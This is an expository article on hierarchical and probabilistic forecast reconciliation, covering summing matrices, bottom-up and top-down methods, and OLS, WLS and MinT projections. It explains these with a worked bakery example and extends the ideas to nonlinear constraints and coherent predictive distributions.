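# Probabilistic forecast reconciliation: the coherent subspace and its extension to integer-valued series

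## Hierarchical time series and their forecasts

Probabilistic forecast reconciliation is a family of statistical methods for forecasting quantities that have to add up. For example, regional sales must sum to national sales, and the nights tourists spend in each state must sum to the national total. Forecasts made separately for each series usually don't add up, and reconciliation adjusts them so that they do. The probabilistic version adjusts whole probability distributions as well as single predicted numbers. Statisticians first developed the theory for continuous variables and have since extended it to counts, for which several of its main tools no longer work. Panagiotelis (2025), in *Forecast reconciliation*, names Google, IBM, Huawei, Volkswagen and the International Monetary Fund among the methods' users.

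### A bakery and its summing matrix

The textbook chapter *Forecasting hierarchies* uses the example of a bakery that makes blueberry muffins and chocolate chip muffins. The baker needs a forecast for each kind to plan production, but only a forecast of the total to order flour, because both kinds use the same flour. The three time series are the flour used for blueberry muffins ($Y_1$), the flour used for chocolate chip muffins ($Y_2$) and their total ($Y_3$). They form a *hierarchy*, a set of time series in which some are fixed sums of others. The most detailed series, here $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, are the *bottom series*, and their sums are the *upper series*.

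Once we know the bottom values we know everything, and a matrix records how:

$$
\begin{pmatrix} Y_1 \\ Y_2 \\ Y_3 \end{pmatrix} = S \begin{pmatrix} Y_1 \\ Y_2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

$S$ is the *summing matrix*. It has one row for each of the $n$ series and one column for each of the $m$ bottom series, so here $n = 3$ and $m = 2$. The first two rows copy the bottom values and the last row adds them. A larger hierarchy changes only the size of the matrix. *Optimal combination forecasts for hierarchical time series* (Hyndman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2010) splits a total into three parts, each part into three more, and each of those into three again. This gives 40 series, 27 of them at the bottom, so $S$ is a $40 \times 27$ matrix. The entries can also be numbers other than zero and one. If the baker recorded dozens of muffins at the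 bottom instead of flour, the last row would hold the flour needed for a dozen of each kind.

The sums can also run over time. Seven days of sales add up to a week of sales, so the daily and weekly totals form a *temporal* hierarchy with the same algebra.

A set of values is *coherent* if it satisfies the summing constraints. Past data are automatically coherent, because the total flour the bakery used is the sum of the flour it used for the two kinds of muffin. Forecasts may not be coherent.

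### Why separate forecasts do not add up

A *base forecast* is a forecast made before imposing the constraints, usually for each series separately. Base forecasts can fail to add up even though the historical data do.

The forecasts would add up if each were the same linear function of its own series' past. Suppose the baker forecasts each series by averaging its last four weeks. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the three forecasts add up. But hardly anyone forecasts this way. A forecaster usually fits a separate model to each series, estimates its parameters from that series alone, and often lets software choose the type of model, and none of these steps ensures that the forecasts add up.

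*Forecasting hierarchies* shows this happening in a simulated hierarchy of three products. One product has an upward trend, one has a yearly seasonal pattern, and the third fluctuates around a constant level. Models fitted to each product separately capture the trend and the seasonality. Both signals are faint in the total, so automatic selection chooses simple exponential smoothing, which forecasts a flat line. The product forecasts add up to a rising seasonal curve, which is inconsistent with the flat forecast for the total, even though each model is defensible for its own series.

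Such inconsistency causes practical problems. If the bakery schedules production from the two muffin forecasts but orders flour from the forecast of the total, it will have too much or too little flour for the muffins it has planned.

### Bottom-up and top-down

The traditional remedy was to forecast at one level only and derive the rest. *Bottom-up* forecasting keeps the forecasts of the bottom series and adds them up. *Top-down* forecasting keeps the forecast of the total and divides it among the bottom series in proportions $p_1$ and $p_2$ that sum to one, often their average shares in the past. (Middle-out forecasting starts at a level in between, adding upwards and dividing downwards.)

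All of these methods have a common form, which OTexts' *Mapping matrices*, a page of an online forecasting textbook, writes as $\tilde{y} = S G \hat{y}$. Here $\hat{y}$ is the vector of base forecasts, $G$ is a matrix of weights that turns them into $m$ bottom-level forecasts, and $S$ then does the summing, so that $\tilde{y}$ is coherent whatever $G$ may be. For the bakery the two traditional choices are

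$$
G_{\text{bottom-up}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
G_{\text{top-down}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & p_1 \\ 0 & 0 & p_2 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

A column of zeros means that the corresponding forecast does not affect the result. Bottom-up forecasting does not use the forecast of the total, while top-down forecasting uses only that forecast.

Bottom-up forecasting starts from the most detailed data, which avoids the loss of information from aggregation, but those data are also the noisiest. The daily sales of one product in one shop may be mostly zeros, and a seasonal pattern that is clear in the total can be too weak to detect there. Bottom-up forecasting cannot use the clearer signal at higher levels. However, a bad forecast for one product affects only that product and the sums that include it.

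Top-down forecasting has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The total is usually smoother and easier to forecast, and OTexts' *Single level approaches* recommends the method for low counts in particular. But it loses the features of individual series, such as their own trends, seasons and special events. If customers shift from blueberry to chocolate chip, fixed historical shares won't reflect the change. Any error in the total also passes down to every series below. Better forecasts of the total can't remove the bias that a fixed split introduces. Even when the forecast of the total is right on average, the bottom forecasts are right on average only if the expected values are in exactly those proportions. Hyndman and colleagues prove that no fixed proportions preserve unbiasedness in general.

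Forecasters argued for decades about the top-down and bottom-up methods. According to Hyndman and colleagues, Grunfeld and Griliches held in 1960 that top-down may be more accurate because detailed data are error-prone, and Orcutt and colleagues replied in 1968 that aggregation loses too much information. Later empirical studies mostly favoured bottom-up. Schwarzkopf and colleagues made an exception in 1988 for cases where the lowest-level data are missing or unreliable.

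### Using every forecast

A top-down method can let the lower levels influence how the total is split. Athanasopoulos, Ahmed and Hyndman (2009), in *Hierarchical forecasts for Australian domestic tourism*, compared five approaches, including a new top-down method that divides the total in proportion to *forecasts* of the lower series instead of their historical shares, so the shares can change over time. But this method requires a forecast of every series, and it is odd to make them all and then use most of them only for their ratios.

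The method of Hyndman and colleagues forecasts every series at every level and treats the results as noisy evidence about the unknown expected values of the bottom series. A regression then finds the bottom values that best fit all the evidence, and $S$ sums them. Turning an incoherent forecast of all series into a coherent one is called *reconciliation*. In the original version, the map is a projection, so it leaves any forecast that already adds up unchanged. The forecaster doesn't have to decide in advance which level to trust, and can use a different model, or human judgement, for each series.

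There is good evidence that this improves accuracy, though it is less uniform than usually reported. Hyndman and colleagues simulated a hierarchy of 15 series a thousand times. The combined forecasts had the smallest average error for all 15 series, and bottom-up errors were 1.12 times as large overall. For the total, the mean absolute errors were 47.6 for the combination, 52.2 for bottom-up and 56.4 for top-down. At lower levels, top-down errors were roughly nine to fourteen times those of the combination, probably in part because the simulated series wander without a fixed level, which makes their past shares a poor guide to their future ones.

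The methods differed less in accuracy on real data. The same paper forecast the number of nights Australians spent travelling within Australia, using 89 series and forecasting one to eight quarters ahead. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error, averaged over the eight horizons.

| Level | Series | Top-down | Bottom-up | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1 | 6.69 | 6.88 | 6.71 |
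| Purpose of travel | 4 | 16.21 | 12.56 | 12.17 |
| States and territories | 28 | 41.14 | 31.04 | 32.82 |
| Capital city or elsewhere | 56 | 50.48 | 41.68 | 45.22 |

Top-down is narrowly the best method for the national total but clearly the worst at every other level. Bottom-up beats the combination at the two lowest levels, but the difference between those two methods across the whole comparison is not statistically significant ($p = 0.655$). Hyndman and colleagues attribute bottom-up's success here to strong trends and seasonality visible even in the most detailed series, and expect it to do worse on noisier data.

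Theory also supports bottom-up in some settings. In *Rediscovering Bottom-Up*, Neubauer and Filzmoser (2024) studied temporal hierarchies in which the series follow ARIMA models, a standard class that predicts a series from its own past values and errors. They showed that the optimal reconciliation there aligns with bottom-up. This makes sense if a well-specified monthly model already contains the information in the annual series. In *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting*, Nugteren, Abolghasemi and colleagues (2026) point out that the current standard method for point forecasts is proven to lower squared error across the hierarchy as a whole, but individual levels may still get worse.

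Reconciliation therefore replaced the single-level methods, although it does not outperform them in every case. Its advantage is that it does not rely on forecasts from a single level, which matters because forecasters seldom know in advance which level would be best.

### Point forecasts and predictive distributions

Everything so far concerned *point forecasts*, which give one number per series, typically the expected value. Many decisions require a *predictive distribution*, which gives a probability to every value the series might take.

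Zhang, Panagiotelis and Kang (2023), in *Discrete forecast reconciliation*, mention a decision that depends on the probability that a shop sells no units of a product on any day of a given week. A manager might want to know this probability before giving the product's shelf space to something else. Suppose the shop sells at most one unit a day, and sells none with probability 0.8. The expected sales are then 0.2 units a day and 1.4 units a week. These are good point forecasts, but they do not determine the probability of a week with no sales.

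The seven daily distributions do not determine the distribution of the weekly total. Suppose each day has a 0.8 chance of no sales. If the days are independent, the chance of selling nothing all week is $0.8^7$, about 0.21. If either every day brings a sale or none does, it is 0.8. The daily distributions are the same in both cases, but the dependence between days differs.

The *marginal* distribution of a series is its distribution taken alone. The *joint* distribution gives the probability of each combination of values for all the series. The marginals can be derived from the joint distribution, but not the other way round. A summing constraint such as $Y_3 = Y_1 + Y_2$ restricts which combinations can occur, so one cannot check whether a forecast respects it by looking at the three marginals separately. Forecasting each series separately produces only marginals. According to Zhang and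 colleagues, forecasters usually multiply these together as if the series were independent, which gives positive probability to combinations that cannot occur.

Comparing predictive distributions takes more care than comparing point forecasts, because we observe only an outcome, not the distribution it came from. A *scoring rule* assigns a penalty to a forecast distribution once the outcome is known. The rule is *proper* if the expected penalty is lowest for the true distribution, so forecasters cannot lower their expected penalty by reporting probabilities they don't believe. It is *strictly* proper if every other distribution has a higher expected penalty.

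Some reasonable-looking penalties are not proper. Suppose the true probability of an empty week is 0.7, and the outcome is 1 if the week is empty and 0 if not. If the penalty is the absolute difference between the outcome and the stated probability, stating 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.42, while stating 1.0 gives only 0.30, so a forecaster does better by exaggerating. The squared difference is a proper penalty. Its average is 0.21 for a stated probability of 0.7 and 0.30 for 1.0, and no other stated probability does better than 0.7.

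### Three numbers that do not add up

Return to the bakery, and measure flour in kilograms. The base forecasts for next week have means

$$
\hat{y} = (4,\ 5,\ 12)
$$

for $Y_1$, $Y_2$ and $Y_3$, in that order. The forecast errors are independent, with variances $(1, 1, 4)$. The typical error is therefore about 1 kilogram for each kind of muffin and 2 kilograms for the total.

The means of the bottom forecasts sum to 9, but the mean forecast of the total is 12, so the forecasts are incoherent by 3. Both figures may be useful, because the 9 comes from the more precise forecasts and the 12 comes from a model of the total's own history, which may show growth that is hard to see in either kind of muffin alone.

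Assuming independent errors is convenient but unrealistic. An unexpected rush for blueberry muffins would push both $Y_1$ and $Y_3$ above their forecasts, so we should expect those errors to move together. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the most likely combination under the base joint distribution is 4, 5 and 12, which is impossible because the first two numbers must add up to the third.

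## The coherent subspace and the projection of point forecasts

The bakery's three base forecasts, 4, 5 and 12, are the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. The amounts of flour the bakery can use all lie on a plane, because the third coordinate must equal the sum of the first two. The base forecast lies off this plane. The main reconciliation methods for continuous variables move it onto the plane in different directions.

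### Two descriptions of one plane

The plane is the bakery's *coherent subspace*, the linear subspace of all real vectors that satisfy the summing constraints. One way to describe it is to build it from the bottom series. Any bottom values $b_1$ and $b_2$ give the coherent vector

$$
b_1 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} + b_2 \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix},
$$

and the two vectors here are the columns of $S$. The coherent subspace is therefore the *span* of those columns, meaning everything one can reach by scaling and adding them. It has $m$ dimensions inside a space of $n$, here two inside three.

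The other description uses the constraint $Y_3 = Y_1 + Y_2$, which is the same as $Y_1 + Y_2 - Y_3 = 0$, or $Cy = 0$ with $C = (1, 1, -1)$. The product $Cy$ is zero exactly when $y$ is perpendicular to $(1, 1, -1)$, so the coherent subspace is the plane through the origin orthogonal to that vector. In a larger hierarchy, $C$ has one row for each upper series. Both descriptions allow negative values, so linear reconciliation can push a small forecast below zero, even though a bakery cannot use a negative amount of flour.

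The second description doesn't mention bottom series at all, so the subspace can't depend on which series we call the bottom. Suppose the baker treats $Y_1$ and $Y_3$ as basic and gets $Y_2$ by subtraction. The summing matrix becomes

$$
S^* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

Its first column is new, but it equals the first column of $S$ minus the second, so the two matrices span the same plane. Panagiotelis, Gamakumara and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation* that any $m$ series can serve as the bottom series, provided they determine the rest.

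This freedom is useful when the series have no obvious bottom level. For example, statisticians compute gross domestic product both as a sum of incomes and as a sum of expenditures, so the same total has two different sets of components. For such cases, *Point and probabilistic forecast reconciliation for general linearly constrained multiple time series* (Girolimetto and Di Fonzo, 2023) starts from $Cy = 0$, picks some series as free, and expresses the others in terms of them. In its small example, the constraints are $X = A_1 + A_2 + B$, $X = C + D$ and $A = A_1 + A_2$. There are seven series and three constraints, so four series are free. If these are $A_2$, $B$, $C$ and $D$, then $A_1 = C + D - B - A_2$.

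### Combining forecasts and summing them

The formula $\tilde{y} = SG\hat{y}$ from the previous section is the linear case of a more general reconciliation map, $\psi = s \circ g$. The function $g$, which may be nonlinear, produces the new bottom values, and $s$ sums them.

A sensible method should leave a forecast unchanged if it already adds up. A linear map onto the coherent subspace with this property is a *projection*, and $SG$ is a projection exactly when $GS = I$, the identity matrix. The map sends any coherent vector $Sb$ to $SGSb$, which equals $Sb$ if $GS = I$. Conversely, if $SGSb = Sb$ for every $b$, then $GSb = b$ for every $b$, because different bottom values always give different coherent vectors. Hence $GS = I$.

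Bottom-up forecasting leaves coherent forecasts unchanged, but top-down forecasting can change them. For example, top-down forecasting with fixed shares of 0.4 and 0.6 turns the coherent forecast $(5, 5, 10)$ into $(4, 6, 10)$.

For the bakery, $GS = I$ leaves only two numbers to choose:

$$
G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 - w_1 & -w_1 & w_1 \\ -w_2 & 1 - w_2 & w_2 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

Multiplying this out gives new bottom forecasts $\hat{y}_1 + w_1 d$ and $\hat{y}_2 + w_2 d$, where $d = \hat{y}_3 - \hat{y}_1 - \hat{y}_2$ is the discrepancy, here 3. Every projection adds a share of the discrepancy to each bottom forecast, and the new total is their sum. Larger hierarchies have $m(n-m)$ such weights, according to Møller, Nystrup and colleagues (2024) in *Forecast Reconciliation with Uncertainty Quantification*, so the hierarchy of 40 series with 27 at the bottom has 351. Møller and colleagues estimate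 the weights by regressing past errors of the bottom forecasts on past discrepancies. If the flour needed for blueberry muffins has tended to exceed its forecast by about a sixth of the discrepancy, $w_1$ should be about $1/6$.

### OLS, WLS and MinT

One natural choice is the coherent point nearest to the base forecast. With Euclidean distance, this is *OLS* (ordinary least squares) reconciliation. The shortest path to a plane is perpendicular to it, so OLS moves the bakery's forecast along $(1, 1, -1)$. One step in that direction adds a kilogram to the forecast for each kind of muffin and subtracts one from the total, which closes the gap of 3 and gives $(5, 6, 11)$.

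OLS moves all three forecasts equally, even though the forecast of the total has four times the variance of the others. It seems better to move the unreliable forecast further. To do so, replace ordinary squared distance by

$$
(\tilde{y} - \hat{y})^\top W^{-1} (\tilde{y} - \hat{y}),
$$

where $W$ describes how large the base forecast errors tend to be and how they move together. The nearest coherent point is then $SG\hat{y}$ with

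$$
G = (S^\top W^{-1} S)^{-1} S^\top W^{-1}.
$$

Setting $W = I$ gives OLS. A diagonal $W$ gives *WLS*, weighted least squares, which allows for different variances but not for correlations. *MinT*, short for minimum trace, uses the full covariance matrix of the base forecast errors. The bakery's errors are independent, so MinT is the same there as WLS with the same variances. Another version of WLS needs no past errors, because it sets each series' variance to the number of bottom series that add up to it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) list it with the other choices of $W$ in *Robust optimal reconciliation for hierarchical time series forecasting with M-estimation*.

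| Method | $W$ | $w_1 = w_2$ | Reconciled forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | none; $G = (I \;\; 0)$ | 0 | (4, 5, 9) |
| OLS | diag(1, 1, 1) | 1/3 | (5, 6, 11) |
| WLS, by number of series | diag(1, 1, 2) | 1/4 | (4.75, 5.75, 10.5) |
| MinT | diag(1, 1, 4) | 1/6 | (4.5, 5.5, 10) |

Girolimetto and Di Fonzo give an equivalent formula in terms of $C$, which is easier to use by hand:

$$
\tilde{y} = \hat{y} - W C^\top (C W C^\top)^{-1} C \hat{y}.
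$$

For MinT, $WC^\top = (1, 1, -4)^\top$, $CWC^\top = 6$ and $C\hat{y} = -3$. The adjustment is half of $(1, 1, -4)$, so each forecast moves in proportion to its variance. The formula also takes less computation. In the hierarchy of 40 series, it requires inverting one $13 \times 13$ matrix, instead of the $40 \times 40$ and $27 \times 27$ matrices in the version with $S$.

Correlation can change the answer a good deal. Suppose the error in the total is the sum of the two muffin errors plus independent noise of variance 2. This error still has variance 4, but it now has covariance 1 with each muffin error. WLS does not use the covariances, so it returns $(4.5, 5.5, 10)$ as before. Under MinT both weights fall to zero, and the result is the bottom-up forecast $(4, 5, 9)$, because the forecast of the total now contains the muffin errors plus independent noise and so adds no information. Neubauer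 and Filzmoser's finding that the optimal reconciliation can align with bottom-up is less surprising given this example.

### Why projection cannot increase the error

In a 2021 paper subtitled *A geometric view with new insights on bias correction*, Panagiotelis, Athanasopoulos, Gamakumara and Hyndman developed a simple argument that reconciliation improves forecasts whatever the outcome. The argument has three premises.

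1. The outcome $y$ is coherent.
2. The reconciled forecast $\tilde{y}$ is coherent.
3. The adjustment $\tilde{y} - \hat{y}$ is orthogonal to the coherent subspace, in the norm that measures the error.

By the first two premises, the remaining error $y - \tilde{y}$ lies within the subspace. By the third, the adjustment is perpendicular to it. The base forecast, the reconciled forecast and the outcome therefore form a right-angled triangle, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

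$$
\|y - \hat{y}\|^2 = \|y - \tilde{y}\|^2 + \|\tilde{y} - \hat{y}\|^2 .
$$

The squared error falls by exactly the squared size of the adjustment. For OLS in the bakery example, this reduction is 3, and the baker knows it before the week begins. The argument does not use probability, so it holds even if the base forecasts are biased or plainly unreasonable.

Two possible outcomes show the limits of this conclusion. The table gives the squared error summed over the three series, then a weighted sum in which each squared error is divided by the variance of the base forecast.

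| Forecast | Outcome (5, 5, 10): squared | Weighted | Outcome (6, 6, 12): squared | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (4, 5, 12) | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Bottom-up (4, 5, 9) | 2 | 1.25 | 14 | 7.25 |
| OLS (5, 6, 11) | 2 | 1.25 | 2 | 1.25 |
| MinT (4.5, 5.5, 10) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 |

OLS cuts the squared error from 5 to 2 in both cases. But if the outcome is $(5, 5, 10)$, the base forecast of $Y_2$ was exactly right, and OLS moves it to 6. The guarantee applies to the squared error summed over the hierarchy, so the error for a single series, such as chocolate chip muffins, can still increase.

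If the outcome is $(6, 6, 12)$, MinT raises the squared error from 5 to 6.5, because the forecast of the total was already correct and MinT moved it the most. The weighted error still falls from 5 to 3.5. MinT's adjustment is orthogonal only in the weighted norm, so the third premise fails for ordinary squared error. Which norm matters depends on what errors cost. If a kilogram of error costs the baker the same in every series, the weighted error gives too little weight to errors in the total.

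Wickramasuriya (2021), in *Properties of point forecast reconciliation approaches*, shows that reconciliation can multiply the size of the forecast error by at most the largest factor by which the matrix $SG$ can stretch a vector. This factor is 1 for OLS and greater than 1 for any other projection. For MinT in the bakery it is $\sqrt{1.5}$, so the squared error can grow by at most half. The outcome $(6, 7, 13)$ reaches this limit, where the squared error rises from 9 to 13.5. Bottom-up, a more slanted projection, can triple the squared error.

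The guarantee also compares the reconciled forecast only with the base forecast, so it doesn't rank the projections. For the outcome $(6, 6, 12)$, OLS has a smaller error than MinT even with MinT's own weights, so the case for MinT has to rest on its average error.

### MinT's optimality and what it requires

Since the outcome is coherent, a projection leaves it unchanged, so the error after reconciliation is $SG$ times the error before. Its covariance matrix is $SGWG^\top S^\top$. If the errors average zero, the trace of this matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries) is the total expected squared error over all series. Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2019), in *Optimal forecast reconciliation for hierarchical and grouped time series*, minimised the trace subject to $GS = I$, which gives the MinT formula. The expected squared errors for the bakery are as follows.

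| Forecast | $Y_1$ | $Y_2$ | $Y_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Bottom-up | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OLS | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| MinT | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.33 | 3 |

MinT is best for each series here as well as for the sum. Wickramasuriya proved that this ranking against OLS and the base forecasts holds in general, and *Forecast Linear Augmented Projection (FLAP)* (2024) contains a related proof that the projection minimises the variance of each series separately. Ando and Narita (2022) found the original derivation of MinT indirect and hard to extend, and they give another in *An Alternative Proof of Minimum Trace Reconciliation*. In practice, forecasts at some levels of a hierarchy do get worse after reconciliation. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which assume unbiased base forecasts and a known covariance matrix, because forecasters rarely have either.

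If the base forecasts are unbiased, meaning right on average over many forecasts, then so are the reconciled ones, because the expected values are coherent and the projection leaves their vector unchanged. *Conformal Prediction for Hierarchical Data* (2024) includes the converse, that among linear maps onto the coherent subspace only projections preserve unbiasedness. Unbiased forecasts can still be wrong on a single occasion. The expected values for next week add up, but the forecasts 4, 5 and 12 do not, so at least one of the three must differ from its expected value.

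A projection can spread bias from one series to the others. If the true means are $(4, 5, 9)$, the muffin models are unbiased and the model for the total always forecasts 3 kilograms too much, MinT turns the mean forecasts $(4, 5, 12)$ into $(4.5, 5.5, 10)$. This reduces the bias in the total to 1 kilogram but adds a bias of 0.5 kilograms to each muffin forecast. In the 2021 study of Australian tourism by Panagiotelis and three co-authors, correcting bias before reconciling did better than either step alone. Another option is to drop the condition $GS = I$ and choose the linear map with the smallest expected error, even if it is biased. Wickramasuriya proved that the best such map is at least as accurate on average as MinT. However, it requires more estimation because all $mn$ entries of $G$ are now free, and the hierarchy of 40 series has 1,080 of them.

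The covariance matrix is the harder problem. The regression of Hyndman and colleagues required the covariance of the *coherency errors*, the gaps between the base forecasts and the true expected values. They did not know this covariance and set it proportional to the identity matrix, which gave OLS. Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman then showed that the matrix cannot be estimated from data, and used the covariance of the ordinary forecast errors instead. In 2021 Wickramasuriya proved that the two matrices lead to the same $G$. They differ only by the random variation of the outcomes around their means, which is coherent and so does not affect the projection. A forecaster can therefore use OLS without assuming that all series are equally hard to forecast.

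Forecast errors can be observed, but there are seldom enough of them to estimate their covariance matrix reliably. The tourism hierarchy of 89 series has 4,005 distinct variances and covariances. Twenty years of quarterly data give only 80 errors per series, fewer than the number of series, so the sample covariance matrix has no inverse. The usual remedy is *shrinkage*, which multiplies the estimated covariances by a factor below one and leaves the variances unchanged. Møller and colleagues describe MinT with shrinkage as the established standard. They also cite several earlier studies which found that fuller approximations of the covariance matrix make reconciled forecasts more accurate but also increase variance.

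A small example in *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) shows how much MinT can depend on shrinkage. The base forecasts are $(1.5, 5.6, 8.7)$, with error variances 4, 9 and 16.6. The covariances are those that arise when the error in the total equals the sum of the other two errors, so the matrix has no inverse. Multiplying the covariances by 0.7 makes it invertible, and MinT then gives $(1.716, 6.086, 7.803)$. The three adjustments are exactly proportional to the variances, as under WLS, so the estimated correlations have no effect on the result, and any other degree of shrinkage would have given the same forecasts.

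### Forecasts that are badly wrong

Because MinT minimises squared adjustments, one very bad base forecast can shift the reconciled forecasts of every other series. Suppose a data error changes the bakery's forecast of the total from 12 to 30. MinT then gives $(7.5, 8.5, 16)$, and the baker plans far too many muffins.

Wang and colleagues replace the squared loss with one that grows more slowly. They first rescale the forecasts using $W$, so that adjustments are measured in units of typical error, and then choose the coherent forecast that minimises the summed loss. Their method accepts any nonnegative convex loss, and squared loss gives MinT again. With absolute loss, moving a muffin forecast by a kilogram adds 1 to the loss, while moving the total by a kilogram adds only 1/2, because its typical error is 2. The loss is therefore smallest when only the total moves, and the result is $(4,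 5, 9)$ whether the base forecast of the total was 12 or 30. The Huber loss is squared for small adjustments and absolute for large ones.

This protection has a cost when the outlying forecast is right. If the outcome is $(6, 6, 12)$, the answer $(4, 5, 9)$ has a squared error of 14, against 6.5 for MinT. Still, in the simulations of Wang and colleagues the robust method lost little when there were no outliers. Absolute loss combined with the simple OLS weighting did well at medium and long horizons, and was sometimes the best method there, which is attractive because it avoids estimating the covariance matrix. (In the bakery that combination would not settle the matter, since with equal weights every way of sharing out the gap costs the same.)

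### Curved constraints

Some constraints are nonlinear. For example, an unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force, and someone may need forecasts of all three. Taking logarithms would make the ratio linear, but it would also make the sums across regions nonlinear. *Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints* (Girolimetto, Panagiotelis and colleagues, 2025) therefore moves the base forecast to the nearest point on the curved surface of coherent values.

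The Pythagorean argument no longer works there. The adjustment is still perpendicular to the surface at the point where it lands, but the surface bends away from its tangent plane, so the line from the reconciled forecast to the outcome need not meet the adjustment at a right angle. Nespoli, Biswas and Medici (2025), in *Geometry of nonlinear forecast reconciliation*, write the exact condition for the error not to grow as

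$$
(\tilde{y} - \hat{y})^\top (y - \tilde{y}) \ge -\tfrac{1}{2} \|\tilde{y} - \hat{y}\|^2 .
$$

With linear constraints, the left side is zero and the condition always holds. In general, the condition requires the outcome to be at least as close to the reconciled forecast as to the base forecast. Nespoli and colleagues prove that it always holds when the surface bounds a convex region and the base forecast lies outside that region. For the parabola $z_2 = z_1^2$, projection always brings a base forecast below the curve closer to the outcome.

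Unfortunately, good separate forecasts tend to lie on the other side, above the curve. Suppose $z_1$ is equally likely to be $-0.5$ or $0.5$, so that $z_2$ is always $0.25$. The best separate forecasts under squared error are the means, 0 and 0.25, and the point $(0, 0.25)$ lies above the curve. The nearest point on the curve is $(0, 0)$. Whichever value of $z_1$ occurs, projection raises the squared error from 0.25 to 0.3125. The example is extreme, but the means can never fall below the parabola, because the average of a square is never less than the square of the average.

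Projection from the wrong side can still reduce the error, but isn't guaranteed to. In simulations by Nespoli and colleagues, their conditions identified only some of the cases in which projection helped. Where improvement isn't guaranteed, they use a coherent predictive distribution to estimate the probability that projection will reduce the error. Girolimetto and colleagues derive a ball around the reconciled forecast such that projection improves the forecast if the coherent outcome falls inside it. The ball grows as the surface gets flatter. For mortality rates in the United States and unemployment rates in Australia, their method gave better forecasts than forecasting the ratio directly or dividing one forecast by another.

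## Coherent and reconciled probability distributions

Projection turned the bakery's forecasts of 4, 5 and 12 kilograms into numbers that add up, $(5, 6, 11)$ under OLS and $(4.5, 5.5, 10)$ under MinT. If the baker has 12 kilograms of flour in stock and wants to know the probability of running out, she needs a predictive distribution, whose outcomes must also add up. In the final version of their article on probabilistic reconciliation (2023), Panagiotelis and colleagues define coherence for distributions and a way to make an incoherent distribution coherent.

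### Two definitions

A coherent distribution can be built from the bottom series. Let $\nu$ be a joint distribution for $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, and let $B$ be any set of bottom values, for example all pairs in which each kind of muffin needs between 4 and 6 kilograms. Summing turns $B$ into a set of coherent vectors $s(B)$, here all triples $(y_1, y_2, y_1 + y_2)$ with $y_1$ and $y_2$ between 4 and 6. The coherent distribution $\breve{\nu}$ satisfies

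$$
\breve{\nu}(s(B)) = \nu(B) \quad \text{for every } B.
$$

If the bakery's bottom forecasts are normal and independent, the pairs in $B$ have probability 0.33, so the triples in $s(B)$ do too. If $B$ contains all possible bottom values, $s(B)$ is the whole coherent subspace and has probability one. Vectors that don't add up therefore have probability zero, as *Probabilistic Reconciliation of Count Time Series* (2022) points out. Each joint distribution of the bottom series gives exactly one coherent distribution of the hierarchy, because the bottom values determine all the others.

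A reconciled distribution starts from a base distribution $\hat{\nu}$ of all $n$ series, which usually gives probability to vectors that don't add up. Let $\psi$ be a reconciliation map and $A$ a set of coherent vectors. The pre-image $\psi^{-1}(A)$ contains every vector, coherent or not, that $\psi$ sends into $A$. The reconciled distribution $\tilde{\nu}$ gives $A$ the base probability of that pre-image:

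$$
\tilde{\nu}(A) = \hat{\nu}(\psi^{-1}(A)).
$$

For the baker, $A$ is the set of coherent triples with a total above 12. OLS turns any triple into one with total $(\hat{y}_1 + \hat{y}_2 + 2\hat{y}_3)/3$, so the pre-image of $A$ is the set of triples with $\hat{y}_1 + \hat{y}_2 + 2\hat{y}_3 > 36$. It includes $(6, 7, 12)$, which OLS sends to a total of 12.33, but not $(4, 5, 13)$, which goes to 11.67. The reconciled probability of running out is the base probability of this pre-image.

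Probabilistic reconciliation extends point reconciliation by applying $\psi$ to every possible outcome instead of a single point. Each outcome keeps its probability when $\psi$ moves it onto the coherent subspace, and the resulting distribution is the *push-forward* of the base distribution. If the base distribution puts all its probability on one point, this reduces to point reconciliation. If $\psi$ is a projection, it leaves a coherent distribution unchanged, just as it does a coherent point.

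Other researchers soon adopted these definitions. *Probabilistic forecast reconciliation under the Gaussian framework* (2021) uses them, as do Girolimetto and Di Fonzo for general linear constraints. *Cross-temporal probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (2023) uses them for series that add up both across products or regions and over time.

### Equal distributions are not enough

Coherence requires that $Y_3 = Y_1 + Y_2$ with probability one. This implies that the total has the same distribution as the sum of its parts, but a joint distribution can meet that weaker condition without being coherent.

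Let $Y_1$, $Y_2$ and $Y_3$ be independent, and measure each as a deviation from its average. Suppose

$$
Y_1 \sim N(0, 1), \qquad Y_2 \sim N(0, 1), \qquad Y_3 \sim N(0, 2).
$$

The sum $Y_1 + Y_2$ also follows $N(0, 2)$, so the weaker condition holds exactly. But the gap $Y_3 - Y_1 - Y_2$ follows $N(0, 4)$, a continuous distribution, so the three values add up with probability zero. The gap is more than a kilogram in either direction 62% of the time. In one case out of eight, both kinds of muffin need more flour than average while the bakery as a whole needs less. Keeping $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ and setting $Y_3$ equal to their sum gives a coherent distribution with the same three marginals.

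Ben Taieb, Taylor and Hyndman (2020) define coherence by the weaker condition in *Hierarchical Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity Demand with Smart Meter Data*. They first describe this condition as a *convolution*, which strictly means the distribution of a sum of independent variables. Their formal definition allows dependence and requires each upper series to have the distribution of the sum of its bottom series under their joint forecast.

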